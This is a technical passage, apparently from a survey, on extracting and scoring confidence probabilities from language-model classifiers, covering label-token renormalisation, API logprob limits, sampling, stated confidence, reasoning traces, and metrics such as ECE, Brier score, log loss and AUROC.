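A general language model has no head for the task, so the usual readout restricts its softmax to the allowed labels, as described earlier. Write $\pi(c\mid x)$ for the probability of label token $c$ after prompt $x$, and $\mathcal Y$ for the set of allowed labels. The renormalised probability is

$$\hat p(c\mid x)=\frac{\pi(c\mid x)}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal Y}\pi(c'\mid x)}.$$

Each label's logit is the product of $h$ with one row of the model's output matrix, so the readout works like a classification head whose rows come from the vocabulary. It requires one pass over the prompt and one generated token.

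Renormalising can change which messages the model seems most certain about. Suppose the moderation model gives "Unsafe" 0.30 and "Safe" 0.02 for one message, with the other 0.68 going to words that would begin a sentence, such as "This". For a second message, it gives "Unsafe" 0.55 and "Safe" 0.45. The second message has the higher raw probability of "Unsafe", but after renormalising, the first has 0.94 and the second still has 0.55. The order changes because the raw probability depends both on which label the model favours and on how likely it is to answer with a bare label.

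Xie and colleagues measured the effect for five open models on seven tasks. Four tasks had fixed labels. In the other three the model answered freely and then judged its own answer with "Yes" or "No". The AUROC here is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, averaged over the tasks:

| Model | Raw confidence | Renormalised confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.538 | 0.748 |
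| Gemma-3-12B | 0.654 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.755 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.799 | 0.810 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.791 | 0.792 |

On two of the tasks, yes/no reading questions and news topics, Gemma-3-4B's raw confidence was worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.457 and 0.427. Renormalising raised them to 0.788 and 0.718. GLM-4-9B's scores barely changed, probably because the model already put nearly all its probability on the labels.

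Xie and colleagues describe renormalised confidence as consistently better, which slightly overstates their results. Of their 35 combinations of model and task, 29 improved, one stayed the same and five got worse. The largest drop was from 0.796 to 0.778, for Qwen3-30B on the reading questions. They also report that calibration error stays similar. Renormalising can only raise the chosen label's probability, so it cannot reduce a model's overconfidence.

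This readout has four common failures.

The sum in the denominator is the model's total probability of giving an allowed label, and the rest of the probability is on unlisted tokens. If the sum is 0.97, the renormalised number describes what the model normally does. If it is 0.03, the number describes an answer the model would hardly ever give, and the prompt needs revising. The sum is worth recording for every message.

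**Spelling variants.** "Unsafe", "unsafe" and " unsafe" with a leading space are different tokens. If a model gives "Unsafe" 0.45, "unsafe" 0.25 and "Safe" 0.30, a script that looks up only the capitalised forms and renormalises returns 0.60 for the unsafe label instead of the correct 0.70. Adding up the variants of each label before renormalising fixes this.

**Top-k cut-offs.** Hosted models return only the most likely tokens at each position. For OpenAI's models the maximum is 20, according to the source code of the AI SDK, a library for calling such models. Xie and colleagues requested the top 20 tokens from their open models too, and assigned a probability of 0 to any label outside the list. This makes the other label's renormalised probability exactly 1, but the true value could be lower, because the missing label could be as likely as the last token on the list. If "Unsafe" has a probability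 of 0.30 and "Safe" is missing from a list of 20, the last listed token has at most 0.70/19, or 0.037, so the renormalised probability of "Unsafe" is between 0.89 and 1. With a list of five, the range is 0.63 to 1. Substituting the last listed probability for the missing one gives a cautious estimate.

When the prompt offers lettered options, the label token is a letter, and a model may favour a particular letter or position. If "unsafe" gets a probability of 0.80 as option A and 0.60 as option B, each number reflects the option order as well as the message. Averaging the two gives 0.70 but requires running the model twice. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) sampled 12 answers to each question in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and shuffled the options to reduce positional bias.

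### Labels of several tokens

Many labels are longer than one token. The probability of a whole label $y=(y_1,\dots,y_T)$ is the product

$$c(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

which the user then renormalises over the label set as before. This takes one pass per label, although the passes can share the work on the prompt. It also takes more access than a single label token, because the user must score text that the model did not write. An API that returns probabilities only for generated tokens does not allow this.

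When one label is the beginning of another, the scoring script should count the token that ends the answer as part of the label. For example, suppose the labels are "safe", "hate" and "hate with threats". The model starts with "safe" 40% of the time and with "hate" 60% of the time, and after "hate" it stops half the time and otherwise adds "with threats". The correct probabilities are then 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If the script omits that token, it gives "hate" the full 0.6, and renormalising yields 0.31, 0.46 and 0.23.

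Some scripts divide the log-probability by the number of tokens so that long labels aren't at a disadvantage. The result is a per-token average, which shouldn't be expected to match how often the label is correct. A label's score also depends on its wording. If the model tends to write "threatening hate speech" instead of the official label, the official label gets a low score for reasons unrelated to the message.

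Yaldiz and colleagues avoid these problems by turning multi-token choices into lettered options, so that a single token always indicates the choice. This is usually better, as long as the user controls for option order.

### What commercial APIs return

Reading a probability from either a label token or a longer label requires token probabilities, which APIs call "logprobs". Anyone who runs an open model can get them, but commercial APIs increasingly restrict them, especially when reasoning is on.

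OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* says to remove requests for token probabilities unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so a user can't read label probabilities from those two. Some requests also fail without an error. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer found that GPT-5.1 accepted a request for the top tokens but returned no probabilities unless the developer also requested them in a second field.

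Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced token probabilities for Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI platform. In a later thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that a classifier requesting the top five tokens had suddenly started receiving only error messages. On the same forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* whether this was a bug, and was told that Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer return token probabilities. The exchange does not cover Gemini 4.

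Developers can call Anthropic's Claude models through OpenAI's SDK. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the request for token probabilities as "ignored", so the call succeeds but the field has no effect. The interface returns exactly one output per call.

It is less clear whether DeepSeek's API returns token probabilities while the model reasons. The client for the API in Spring, a Java framework, has fields for them. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* lists four settings, including temperature, that have no effect during reasoning. Token probabilities are not on that list, but this does not prove that the API returns them, so a user should send a test request first.

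For many of the strongest commercial models, then, a user has only text to work with.

### Repeated sampling

A user who sees only text can send the same prompt $n$ times and count how often each label comes back:

$$\hat p(c\mid x)=\frac{n_c}{n}.$$

For a model that answers with a bare label, sampling repeatedly and counting the labels is a noisy, compute-intensive way to estimate the label-token probability $p$. With $n$ samples, the estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At $p=0.7$, the standard error is 0.14 with ten samples, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 84 samples.

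Small samples also exaggerate confidence, because the user picks the label that happened to come up more often. If a model is evenly split between two labels, the more common label in ten samples has an average share of 0.62. With fifty samples the average is still 0.56. A label that never comes up gets a probability of 0, which ten samples can't justify. Adding one imaginary sample per label before dividing avoids the zeros.

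The count reflects the model's own probabilities only at temperature 1. A temperature $T$ divides the logits by $T$ before sampling, so at $T=0.3$ a label with a probability of 0.7 comes up 94% of the time, and at $T=0$ it comes up every time. With reasoning on, OpenAI tells developers in its guide to remove the temperature setting, and DeepSeek's API ignores it, so the provider controls the sampling.

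With free-form answers, the user must also group the samples by meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues did this with 50 answers per question, sampled at temperature 1. For most of the mathematics, they extracted the final answer with a simple text pattern, and elsewhere they used a second language model to group the answers. Grouping is easy with a fixed label set, but a script must still handle refusals and answers such as "probably unsafe".

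### Probabilities stated in words

The remaining method is to ask the model for a probability. The model writes a number $s$, and the user takes $\hat p=s$. This uses a few extra tokens and works through any chat interface. Asking for the probability of a named label, such as "unsafe", is better than asking for the model's confidence in its answer. With two labels a user can convert one into the other, but with five labels a confidence of 0.6 doesn't show how the remaining 0.4 is divided among the other four.

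The case for using a model's stated confidence goes back to *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), which tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, all trained with RLHF, on three question-answering datasets. Stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the models' token probabilities. It often halved the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping predictions by confidence.

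Measurements of newer models are less encouraging. Finlay and colleagues used RLVR to train a 7-billion- and a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The models stated a confidence after each answer, but the reward depended only on correctness and output format. On held-out mathematics problems, the 7B model was right 78.9% of the time and had an ECE of 0.211. On GPQA, the 30B model was right 59.9% of the time and had an ECE of 0.400. In both cases the ECE nearly equals the error rate, which is what happens when a model states a confidence of about 100% every time.

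After the training, the stated numbers also stopped separating right answers from wrong ones on some tasks. The 7B model's AUROC on mathematics fell from 0.644 to 0.502, and the 30B model's AUROC on GPQA fell from 0.626 to 0.503. On trivia questions the 7B model's AUROC was still 0.674, down from 0.763, and on one very hard set of factual questions it rose slightly. The correctness reward did not act directly on the stated numbers, so these changes seem to be the kind of drift that the previous section described as possible.

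Finlay and colleagues studied only stated confidence, so we can't tell from their figures whether token probabilities would have been better calibrated. But the figures do show that the advantage found in 2023 can no longer be safely assumed for models trained with RLVR. A reward can also train a model to state good probabilities, and both models became far better calibrated when they added one.

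### Models that reason first

When a model reasons first, its trace $r$ varies from one run to the next. The label probability for the message is then an average over traces:

$$P(c\mid x)=\sum_r \pi(r\mid x)\,\pi(c\mid x,r)\;\approx\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi(c\mid x,r_i).$$

A single run yields only one term, $\pi(c\mid x,r_i)$, the probability of the label given what that trace has just concluded.

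Suppose a user runs the moderation model ten times on one message. Seven traces end in "unsafe" and three in "safe", and each time the label token has a probability of 0.99. The "unsafe" probability is 0.99 in seven runs and 0.01 in three, so the average is $(7\times0.99+3\times0.01)/10=0.696$. A user who stopped after one run would instead report near certainty, and in three of the ten runs the reported label would be "safe".

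Two experiments by Yaldiz and colleagues show that real models behave much like this. They tested three Qwen3 models as Alibaba released them, before any further training, on a dataset of multiple-choice common-sense questions and the moderation dataset described earlier. In the first experiment, they sampled 64 outputs per question at temperature 1 and counted how often the label token had a probability above 0.99.

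In the second test, they took a question that the model had answered with near certainty and replaced the model's trace with one from another question in the same dataset, chosen at random from traces that led to a different label. They checked whether the model switched to that label.

| Model | Label token over 0.99, common sense | Label token over 0.99, moderation | Decision flipped, common sense | Decision flipped, moderation |
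|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 97.6% | 99.8% | 92.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.9% | 94.6% | 96.9% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.9% | 97.2% | 99.4% | 96.9% |

The flipped labels again had probabilities extremely close to 1, even though the trace was about a different question. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that generating the label token is an extraction step, in which the model copies the trace's conclusion without assessing it. The evidence for this is strong, but if a trace ends with an explicit verdict, that sentence alone may determine the label. The experiment therefore does not show what the model would do with the reasoning if the verdict were removed.

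Their second conclusion is that the models produce no calibrated outputs which reinforcement learning could strengthen. This is harder to accept, because the first experiment looks at label tokens one trace at a time and does not show how often the 64 traces for one question disagreed. If 45 of them end in "unsafe" and 19 in "safe", every label token can have a probability above 0.99 while the average probability of "unsafe" is about 0.70. A model can therefore be uncertain about a message without any single label token reflecting it.

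The distinction also affects comparisons between training methods. In the study by Yaldiz and colleagues, the SFT models output the label directly, so the probability of the label token is the whole label probability. The GRPO models reason first, so the probability of the label token depends on the particular trace that came before it. Some of the difference in measured calibration may therefore come from comparing two different quantities.

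### Are averaged traces calibrated?

Averaging gives the probability that the model will output "unsafe", which may differ from the probability that the message is unsafe. For example, if each trace is independently right with probability 0.7, the majority of 50 traces is right more than 99% of the time, so a confidence of 0.7 in the majority label is much too low. If all the traces make the same mistake, they agree on the wrong label and the confidence is too high.

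Nakkiran and colleagues found that, with reasoning traces, pretrained models were underconfident on both grade-school and competition mathematics. On the grade-school problems, the most common answer was nearly always right but often had only a weak plurality. Instruction-tuned models were also underconfident on the grade-school problems, but they were overconfident on the competition problems. Averaging therefore removes the artefact of the final label token but doesn't guarantee calibration, and the direction of the remaining error depends on the task.

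They also tested when calibration is likely to be poor. They trained a small add-on to each of several pretrained Qwen2.5 models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's answers. Models whose add-ons predicted this distribution well tended to be better calibrated. This suggests that averaging is more likely to give calibrated probabilities for labels a model could guess immediately than for problems it has to work out. The test used only mathematics and pretrained models, so applying this result to a reinforcement-trained moderation model is an extrapolation.

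### Confidence before and after reasoning

CALIBER separates two probabilities that a reasoning model could be asked to state. With $\hat y$ for the model's answer, they are

$$P(\text{right}\mid x)\quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{right}\mid x,r,\hat y).$$

A model can state two probabilities. The first, stated before reasoning, is the chance that a fresh run will succeed, averaged over traces. The second is the chance that the answer it has given is correct. Finlay and colleagues trained their two models to state both, using the success rate over 32 runs as the target for the first and the correctness of the single answer as the target for the second.

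Confidence after reasoning was much more informative than confidence before it, especially in the 30B model. On the mathematics problems, that model's average confidence before reasoning was 0.936 when it went on to answer correctly and 0.912 when it did not. After reasoning, the averages were 0.868 and 0.646. On GPQA, the averages for correct and incorrect answers were 0.890 and 0.888 before reasoning, and 0.648 and 0.504 after.

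From these figures, average confidence on GPQA was about 0.89 before reasoning and 0.59 after, while accuracy was 58%. The 7B model did better before reasoning, at least on mathematics, with averages of 0.785 and 0.626. Finlay and colleagues report that the reward for the first number gives a weak training signal because all runs of a question share one target. This may be why that number stayed so uninformative in the larger model.

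In one of their examples, the 7B model was asked how many people each flu patient infects per round, given 196 cases after two rounds. It set up the wrong equation, got about 13.5 when the answer had to be a whole number, and settled on 14. Its stated confidence fell from 0.80 before reasoning to 0.30 afterwards. The lower confidence reflected a clear sign of trouble in the trace, whereas the probability of a label token that merely copies the conclusion would not have.

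Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets to see whether the pairing matters. On mathematics, the swap slightly improved the 7B model's calibration, with an ECE of 0.024 rather than 0.028. On the three datasets unlike the training data, the original pairing had the lower ECE for both models. For example, the 30B model's ECE on GPQA was 0.025 with the original pairing and 0.143 after the swap.

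Self-evaluation, which Xie and colleagues used for free-form tasks, takes less compute to check a finished answer. The user appends "Is this answer correct? Answer only Yes/No." and renormalises the probabilities of the two label tokens. On trivia questions, this gave Qwen3-4B a respectable AUROC of 0.829 for separating right from wrong answers, but most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. About 22% of questions got a confidence below 0.01, 69% got 0.9 or more, and only 6% fell between 0.1 and 0.9. The model answered 54% of the questions correctly, so even if every correct answer was in the top group, at most 78% of that group was right. Self-evaluation can sort answers for review, but its scores need correction before they are used as probabilities.

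### Which readout to use

| Situation | Readout | Cost per message | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, labelled examples and a stable label set | Classification head | One pass | Overfitting when examples are few |
| Token probabilities, no reasoning, one-token labels | Label tokens, with variants added up and renormalised | One pass for each option order | Total probability on the allowed labels |
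| Weights, and labels that letters can't replace | Whole-label scoring, including the end of the answer | One pass per label | Labels that begin other labels |
| Model reasons first, and accuracy of the number matters more than cost | Average over traces, from label tokens or plain counts | One full trace per sample, often 50 or more | Number of samples, temperature, and direction of any remaining error |
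| Text-only access without reasoning | Repeated sampling | One short call per sample | Temperature, and labels that never come up |
| Text-only access and a budget of one call | Stated probability, after any reasoning | A few extra tokens | Whether the numbers vary and track accuracy on labelled cases |
| Free-form or reasoned answers that need sorting for review | Self-evaluation with "Yes" and "No" | One extra pass | Values bunched near 0 and 1 |

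## Scoring the probabilities

A readout produces a list of probabilities, which an evaluator can compare with the true labels. There are several ways to turn that comparison into a score, and they can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Two moderation models that label the same 1,000 messages "safe" or "unsafe" show how this happens:

| Model | Confidence | Messages | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
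| A | 0.95 | 400 | 380 |
| A | 0.80 | 400 | 320 |
| A | 0.60 | 200 | 120 |
| B | 0.99 | 1,000 | 850 |

B is more accurate, with 850 right answers to A's 820. A's confidence matches its accuracy in every row, while B's confidence is 14 points too high and the same for every message, much like that of a model trained for a long time on a 0/1 reward.

### Reliability diagrams and ECE

A reliability diagram groups answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin as a point, with its average confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of correct answers on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Model A has three points on the diagonal, while model B has a single point 0.14 below it.

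The expected calibration error is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ answers and has average confidence $c_m$ and accuracy $a_m$, then

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,|a_m-c_m| .$$

This gives 0 for A and 0.14 for B. Many papers multiply ECE by 100, which would make B's 14. Two related measures are the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, and the root-mean-square error, which squares the gaps before averaging and so gives more weight to large ones.

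Because ECE uses absolute values, it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A model with a confidence of 0.71 on every message and 850 right answers would also have an ECE of 0.14. For this reason, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports average confidence minus accuracy, which is +0.14 for B and −0.14 for the underconfident model. However, overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another in this signed gap.

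ECE also ignores sharpness, so a constant confidence of 0.82 with 820 right answers would score 0, the same as A. Yaldiz and colleagues therefore advise reading ECE together with the diagram and a histogram of the confidence values. They treat a model whose values cluster in a narrow range as uncalibrated for practical purposes, although strictly it may only lack sharpness. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends showing sharpness on the diagram, because diagrams without it made two recalibration methods much harder to compare.

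### How the bins affect the result

Equal-width bins divide the scale into intervals of the same length, such as 0.1. Language models often give most of their answers a confidence near 1, so these bins leave much of the scale nearly empty and put 0.91 and 0.999 in the same bin. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of answers, so more of their edges fall where the answers are concentrated. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) presents them as a compromise between bias and variance, and Yaldiz and colleagues use them. Equal-mass bins work less well when many values are identical, as B's are, because the evaluator has to assign tied answers to bins arbitrarily.

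Errors can cancel inside a bin. Suppose the more confident answers in A's middle group were right less often, with 150 right out of 200 at a confidence of 0.85 and 170 right out of 200 at 0.75. Ten equal-width bins keep these two sets of answers apart and give an ECE of 0.04. Three equal-width bins combine them with the answers at 0.95, so the gaps cancel exactly and the ECE is 0. Merging bins can lower ECE but never raise it. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, quote an earlier review's warning that the choice of bins allows an analyst to "fudge results".

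Narrower bins do not solve the problem, because ECE can jump when the probabilities barely move. If, among A's 200 answers at 0.6, the 120 right ones rise to 0.601 and the 80 wrong ones fall to 0.599, a bin edge at 0.6 separates the right answers from the wrong ones, and the ECE rises from 0 to 0.096. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically where such jumps occur.

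Kernel methods avoid bin edges by averaging over nearby answers. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, define

$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma=\int_0^1\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_\sigma(t,f_i)\,(y_i-f_i)\right|dt,$$

where $f_i$ is the confidence of answer $i$, $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $K_\sigma$ is a bell-shaped weight of width $\sigma$ centred on $f_i$. The error shrinks as $\sigma$ grows, and they choose the width at which the two are equal, so the user has nothing to set. The result is still 0 for A and 0.14 for B. For the altered version of A, with its values of 0.599 and 0.601, it is only about 0.009. It also has a concrete meaning, since shifting the predictions by at most twice this amount on average is enough to make them perfectly calibrated.

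Several calibration measures have easily confused names. Lane describes another "smooth ECE", which smooths the outcomes with a fixed width of 0.01. The smooth calibration error in the theorem of Błasiok and colleagues is a third measure.

Dimitriadis and colleagues still use bins, but an algorithm chooses them. It sorts the answers by confidence, puts each in its own group, and merges neighbouring groups whenever the group with lower confidence has the higher accuracy. The remaining groups are the bins. The user no longer has to choose them, but the method assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises.

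### Errors that differ between labels

All the measures so far look only at the chosen label. The class-wise error, also called static calibration error, calculates an ECE for each label's probability and averages over the $K$ labels:

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_{mk}}{n}\,|y_{mk}-p_{mk}| ,$$

where $p_{mk}$ is the average probability of label $k$ in bin $m$, and $y_{mk}$ is how often that label is correct there.

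The class-wise error reflects the offsetting mistakes in the earlier example, where "unsafe" labels were right 70% of the time and "safe" labels 90%. If A's 400 answers at 0.8 are split evenly between the two labels with those accuracies, and its other groups are calibrated for both labels, the ECE for confidence is still 0 but the class-wise error is 0.04.

When there are many labels, the average can hide badly wrong probabilities for one of them. With 77 labels, for example, the formula divides that label's error by 77. A user who cares most about one label, such as "unsafe", therefore needs a separate reliability diagram for that label's probability.

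### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-y_i)^2 .$$

Each of B's right answers adds $0.01^2=0.0001$ to the sum and each wrong one adds $0.99^2=0.9801$, which gives an average score of 0.147. A's score is 0.131. Lower scores are better, so A ranks ahead of B despite being less accurate.

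With two labels, it makes no difference whether $f_i$ is the confidence in the chosen label or the probability of "unsafe", provided that $y_i$ refers to the same event. With more labels, the full score sums the squared differences over all of them. Brier's original 1950 version is this sum, which ranges from 0 to 2, while *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2025) divides it by the number of labels. B would score 0.294 by the original version and 0.147 by the divided one, so scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same convention.

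The score splits into three parts. Within a group of answers that all have probability $c_m$ and frequency $a_m$, the mean squared difference is $(c_m-a_m)^2+a_m(1-a_m)$. Averaging over the groups, with $\bar a$ for the overall frequency, gives

$$\mathrm{BS}=\underbrace{\sum_m\frac{n_m}{n}(c_m-a_m)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_m\frac{n_m}{n}(a_m-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

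Reliability is the square of the root-mean-square calibration error, so a lower value is better despite the name. Resolution is higher when the groups differ more in how often the event occurs. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is.

The event can be "the answer is right" or "the message is unsafe". For the second, suppose that each row of the opening table divides evenly between the two labels and is equally accurate on both, so that half of all messages are unsafe. The two choices give different splits of the same score:

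| Model and event | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, answer is right | 0 | 0.017 | 0.148 | 0.131 |
| B, answer is right | 0.020 | 0 | 0.128 | 0.147 |
| A, message is unsafe | 0 | 0.119 | 0.250 | 0.131 |
| B, message is unsafe | 0.020 | 0.123 | 0.250 | 0.147 |

B's confidence does not help predict which of its answers are right, so its resolution for that event is zero. However, its label probabilities divide the messages into a group that is 85% unsafe and one that is 15% unsafe, which gives them slightly higher resolution than A's. B's Brier score is worse only because of the reliability term, which recalibration can reduce. Decomposing the score by label is safer for comparing two models because the uncertainty term is then the same for both, whereas it depends on each model's accuracy when the score is decomposed by whether answers are right.

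The formula is exact only if all answers in a group have the same probability. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid this restriction by replacing each probability with the observed frequency in the bins that their algorithm chooses. If $\bar S$ is the original score, $\bar S_C$ the score after this replacement and $\bar S_R$ the score of a constant forecast at the base rate, then

$$\bar S=(\bar S-\bar S_C)-(\bar S_R-\bar S_C)+\bar S_R .$$

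The three parts are again miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty, and the formula works for any proper scoring rule. In an application to day-ahead forecasts of solar flares, the Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had half the miscalibration of those from Belgium's Royal Observatory (0.007 against 0.014). But the Belgian forecasts had better discrimination (0.053 against 0.035) and a better Brier score (0.172 against 0.184).

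### Log loss

Log loss depends on $q_i$, the probability that the model gave to the true label:

$$\mathrm{LL}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i .$$

A scores 0.414 and B scores 0.699. Each of B's right answers adds 0.01 to its total loss and each wrong one adds 4.61, so the 150 errors account for almost all of the loss.

Unlike the Brier score, log loss has no upper limit. If B gave the same answers with a confidence of 0.9999, its Brier score would rise from 0.147 to 0.150 and its ECE from 0.14 to 0.15, but its log loss would double to 1.38. This difference matters for models trained with a 0/1 reward, because their probabilities tend to be this extreme.

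The Brier score and log loss differ because they weight decision costs differently. Each ratio of false-alarm cost to miss cost has its own threshold $\theta$, and a proper score for two labels is a weighted average of the costs at all thresholds. Dimitriadis and colleagues show that the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, whereas log loss weights them in proportion to $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, which grows without limit near 0 and 1. Log loss therefore suits a moderator who passes messages automatically only if their "unsafe" probability is below 0.001. Ferrer and Ramos prefer log loss in high-stakes uses for this reason.

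A single answer that gives zero probability to the actual outcome makes log loss infinite, as happened with the Korean solar forecasts. The same happens when a language model states 100% confidence in a wrong answer, or when probabilities are estimated from repeated samples and the correct label never appears. The usual remedy is to clip the probabilities, for example to between 0.001 and 0.999. The clipping limit then largely determines the score of a model that is always certain. If such a model is wrong 15% of the time, lowering the limit from 0.001 to 0.0001 adds about 0.35 to its log loss, so any report of the result should include the limit.

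Log loss is easier to interpret when divided by the log loss of a constant forecast at the base rates. Half the messages are unsafe, so the constant forecast is 0.5 and its log loss is $\log 2=0.693$. The normalised log loss is then 0.60 for A and 1.01 for B. B's probabilities are therefore slightly worse than answering 0.5 every time, even though 85% of its labels are correct. The Brier score is less severe, with normalised values of 0.52 for A and 0.59 for B.

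Real models can show the same contrast. Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, prompted a 1-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.2 to classify texts from five datasets. Its labels were better than a constant guess on all five, but its normalised log loss was above 1 on four and reached 2.24 on a set of banking queries.

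### AUROC and handing over uncertain cases

AUROC compares every positive case with every negative one. If $s_i$ is the score of positive case $i$ and $s_j$ that of negative case $j$, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i\in+}\sum_{j\in-}\left(\mathbf 1[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[s_i=s_j]\right).$$

When right answers are the positive cases and wrong answers the negative ones, A has $820\times180=147{,}600$ pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 86,400 of them, and 42,800 are ties, so the AUROC is 0.73. B's pairs are all ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. When the cases are unsafe and safe messages, divided evenly as before, the AUROC is 0.89 for A and 0.85 for B. If a paper doesn't state which cases it compares, its AUROC could be either kind, and for B the two differ by 0.35.

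AUROC cannot detect miscalibration. The version that measures how well a model's probabilities separate its right answers from its wrong ones also tests each model on its own errors. A weak model that makes many easily spotted mistakes can therefore outscore a strong model whose few mistakes are subtle. Dimitriadis and colleagues cite an example in which deliberately distorted probabilities have a higher expected AUROC than the true ones. They suggest the discrimination part of the Brier score as an alternative.

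A simpler measure of whether confidence is useful is the classifier's accuracy on the cases left after a person takes the least confident ones. If the moderator sends A's 200 messages at 0.6 to a person, A is right on 700 of the other 800, or 87.5%. B gives every message the same confidence, so the moderator can only pick 200 at random, and B's expected accuracy on the rest stays at 85%. If the person never makes a mistake, the whole system gets 900 messages right with A and about 880 with B. A is more accurate than B on the remaining messages only when the person takes more than 120.

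### Why ECE can track the error rate

For a model that is always close to certain, ECE is almost the same number as the error rate. To derive this, let $e$ be the error rate and $\delta$ the average amount by which confidence falls short of 1. The gap in any bin is

$$|a_m-c_m|=|(1-a_m)-(1-c_m)|,$$

the difference between the bin's error rate and its average shortfall. Averaging over the bins gives

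$$e-\delta\;\le\;\mathrm{ECE}\;\le\;e+\delta .$$

This holds for any choice of bins. If no bin is underconfident, ECE is exactly $e-\delta$, which for B is $0.15-0.01=0.14$.

Now suppose further training raises B's number of right answers to 900 while its confidence stays at 0.99. Its ECE falls from 0.14 to 0.09. Calibration has improved, because 0.99 is closer to 0.90 than to 0.85. But the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers is still 0.5, so the confidence still doesn't help find errors.

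*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) proves a more general version. Let $\mu_1$ be the average confidence when the model is right, $\mu_0$ the average when it is wrong, and $a$ the accuracy. If every bin is overconfident, then

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\mu_0-a\,(1-\mu_1+\mu_0).$$

ECE falls when a model's accuracy rises but its confidence on right answers and its confidence on wrong answers stay the same. With mean confidence of $\mu_1=0.95$ on right answers and $\mu_0=0.85$ on wrong ones, each extra percentage point of accuracy lowers ECE by 0.9 points. The more accurate of two models can therefore have a lower ECE even if its confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

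The moderation results of Yaldiz and colleagues follow this pattern closely. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Error rate before GRPO | ECE before GRPO | Error rate after GRPO | ECE after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.80 | 16.17 | 12.20 | 12.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25.93 | 24.29 | 11.02 | 11.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.22 | 17.33 | 11.19 | 10.68 |

Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of the fall in ECE after reinforcement learning to higher accuracy, and the formula suggests that the models also became more confident. If every bin was overconfident, the error rate minus ECE equals the average shortfall from full confidence. For Qwen3-4B, this difference shrank from 1.64 percentage points to 0.02, so its average confidence rose from about 98.4% to nearly 100% while its ECE more than halved.

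The same caution applies to rankings of different models. *MSQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions from many languages and cultures, reports an ECE of 34.1 for GPT-5.2-high and 68.2 for Qwen3-Next, and calls GPT-5.2-high's calibration reasonable. Most of the models tested were right only 20 to 50% of the time when their confidence was above 90%. If Qwen3-Next was overconfident throughout, its ECE of 68.2 means its accuracy was below 32%. Part of the ranking therefore probably reflects differences in the models' accuracy.

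*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. For example, a model that always has a confidence of 0.99 and is right 97% of the time has an ECE of only 0.02.

### The dispute over ECE

Ferrer and Ramos argue that evaluators should not judge the quality of a model's probabilities by ECE or any other calibration measure, mainly because calibration is only one component of that quality. If one model has lower ECE and another has higher accuracy, those two numbers don't determine which model's probabilities are better, but the average of a proper score does.

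They illustrate this with two image classifiers. One had an ECE of 0.8% after recalibration and a normalised log loss of 0.101. The other, which was not recalibrated, had an ECE of 3.2% and a normalised log loss of 0.092. The less calibrated model also led to better decisions under all three sets of costs they tried.

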